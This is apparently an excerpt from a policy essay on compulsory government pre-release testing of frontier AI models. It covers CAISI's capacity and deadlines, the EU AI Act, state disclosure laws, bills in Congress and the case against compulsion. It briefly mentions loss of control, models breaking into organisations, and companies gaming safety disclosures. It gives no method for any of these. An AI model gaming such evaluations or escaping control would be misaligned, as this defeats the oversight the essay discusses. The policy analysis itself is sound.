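Khan describes OpenAI's design as a well-funded government red team with a disclosure requirement, and she finds it workable for most risks. It would improve on the present arrangement, because the company with $0.5 billion at stake might delay the release if it had to publish the warning it was ignoring.

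Its effect depends on how many evaluations CAISI can finish on time. In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 models have a serious flaw, and the test catches 40 of them if CAISI finishes every evaluation. If it finishes only 60% on time, it catches 24, and the number of flawed models that go on sale with no warning rises from 10 to 26.

The shortfall would be worst when companies release several models at once. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them. An agency with enough specialists for only two thorough reviews would have let the third through untested. A developer that feared a thorough test could choose a busy week to submit its model.

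A House discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan implies roughly $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. Khan thinks computing power would be the smaller expense, because running a finished model costs far less than training one. The scarce resources are secure facilities for classified work and experts whom AI companies also want to hire.

She suggests that when the deadline passes, a time-limited extension should replace automatic permission to launch. Under automatic permission, an understaffed evaluator costs companies nothing, whereas an extension that cost them $10 million a day would give them a strong reason to lobby for more staff. But officials could then delay a model they disliked by working slowly, so the law would have to limit the number of extensions.

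Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would give NSA a stronger position than OpenAI would give CAISI, since developers would generally have to follow NSA's recommendations before launching a model. But they could still launch if the government didn't finish testing in time, and the bill allows only one 30-day extension.

Khan also worries about who writes the tests. Neither loss of control nor recursive self-improvement has an agreed measure, and OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures with the companies. Whoever defines these measures decides what counts as dangerous, so if the companies shape them, models could pass a compulsory test even though a tougher voluntary one would have flagged them.

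### The laws already on the books

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the strongest powers. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test their models, including with simulated attacks, to reduce the serious risks they find, and to report serious incidents. Developers arrange these tests themselves and need no permit to launch. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model itself, demand the access it needs, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

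A company with hypothetical sales of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, five times the cost of a month's delay in the example. The Act could therefore influence a launch that no official had examined, mainly because the company would fear enforcement afterwards. The Commission has no fixed period before release in which to test a model.

American state laws concentrate on disclosure. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model at release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The report must describe the role outside evaluators played, but the law does not require a government test or an outside audit, and it does not let California hold back a model. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, so its effect on releases is still unknown. The Decoder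 groups Illinois's SB 315 with these two as a transparency bill.

Disclosure laws can give testing a little more influence, because a company that hides a known danger risks a penalty as well as a scandal. But companies have a lot of control over what they disclose. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another, its Responsible Scaling Policy, for its real decisions. He doubts that lawmakers can write risk-report requirements that a reluctant company could not game.

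OpenAI wants Congress to turn the state laws into a national one and then stop states from regulating the same risks. Khan warns that Congress can override state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to build its tests. Until then, companies might face neither the state rules nor a working federal replacement.

### What Congress might pass

Senators were already negotiating a stronger law in September. They considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders asking them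 to set binding standards, require independent audits and preserve states' right to go further (ARI, 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado called for a select committee on AI and named "robust third-party evaluation requirements" among his priorities, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Chuck Schumer's office promised comprehensive legislation. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, saw no need for a new committee but hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risk.

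Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, and have introduced bills to ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar's version would pause the training and release of advanced systems until the department had staff and rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, test results could not speed up or delay the release of a covered model, because releasing it would already be illegal. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Casar dismissed Amodei's principles as too weak.

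Trump remains the main obstacle to legislation. The Associated Press describes him as hostile to anything that might hinder the industry (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the administration would veto whatever Congress enacted. Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

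A bill can affect companies even if it never becomes law. In the earlier example based on Segerson and Miceli's model, a testing law would cost a company $400 million per release. If the election raised the chance of such a law from 20% to 40%, the company would accept voluntary measures costing up to $160 million instead of $80 million. If each day of delay cost $10 million, it would accept a delay of up to 16 days instead of eight.

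### The case against compulsion

Even with a 30-day limit on each review, compulsory review could be slow because developers continually improve their models after launch. If a developer shipped a substantial update every month and each needed a 30-day review, it would be under review all year. Exempting small updates would help, but deciding which updates count as small could take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan points out that four years later officials had still not settled which incidents it covered.

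The burden might fall hardest on newcomers. A start-up whose model crossed the threshold would have to pay for audits and wait for its evaluation, while an established company would already have a department to handle both. Anthropic's June proposal covers models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, but only if the developer has more than $500 million in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Few start-ups would meet that financial condition. A critic quoted by Hot Air complains that the computing threshold is about a hundredth of what today's frontier models use, but doesn't mention the financial condition.

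A shortage of expertise is a more serious problem. A new agency would have to evaluate models, write standards, license private testers and measure self-improvement all at once, while the labs can offer the same people higher pay. Khan thinks it would have to hire from the companies it evaluates, which would require strict rules on conflicts of interest. Private testers could take some of the work, but Gottheimer says they lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. Khan thinks that, with only about five frontier developers to assess, government staff could work faster and more independently than a private industry built from nothing.

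Karnofsky warned in 2024 that rules made too early could be badly designed and obstruct progress, because the risks were poorly understood and a mature science of managing them might take decades to develop. The argument is somewhat weaker now that models have broken into real organisations and testers can measure hacking skill quite well. It still applies to loss of control, because a law that required models to pass a test nobody knew how to design would either stop every release or allow releases on weak evidence.

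After the events of June, it is easy to imagine a president with a permanent power to block models punishing a company that criticised him or protecting one that supported him. Refusing to create that power would not remove the danger, because the administration stopped Anthropic without it. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal might restrain officials more than the present arrangement does, if it also limited their use of export controls to block models.

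Companies may also become less candid with testers who have the power to ban their models. American aviation deals with a similar problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which studies the reports, rather than to the FAA, which can punish them. An AI law could likewise let CAISI keep its working relationship with developers and give another agency the power to stop a release. If CAISI never shared its findings with that agency, a company could admit a flaw and release the model anyway, but if it shared everything, companies would treat it as the regulator. CAISI could instead report only severe flaws that a developer didn't plan to fix before release, so a company could tell testers about a flaw it was fixing without risking a ban.
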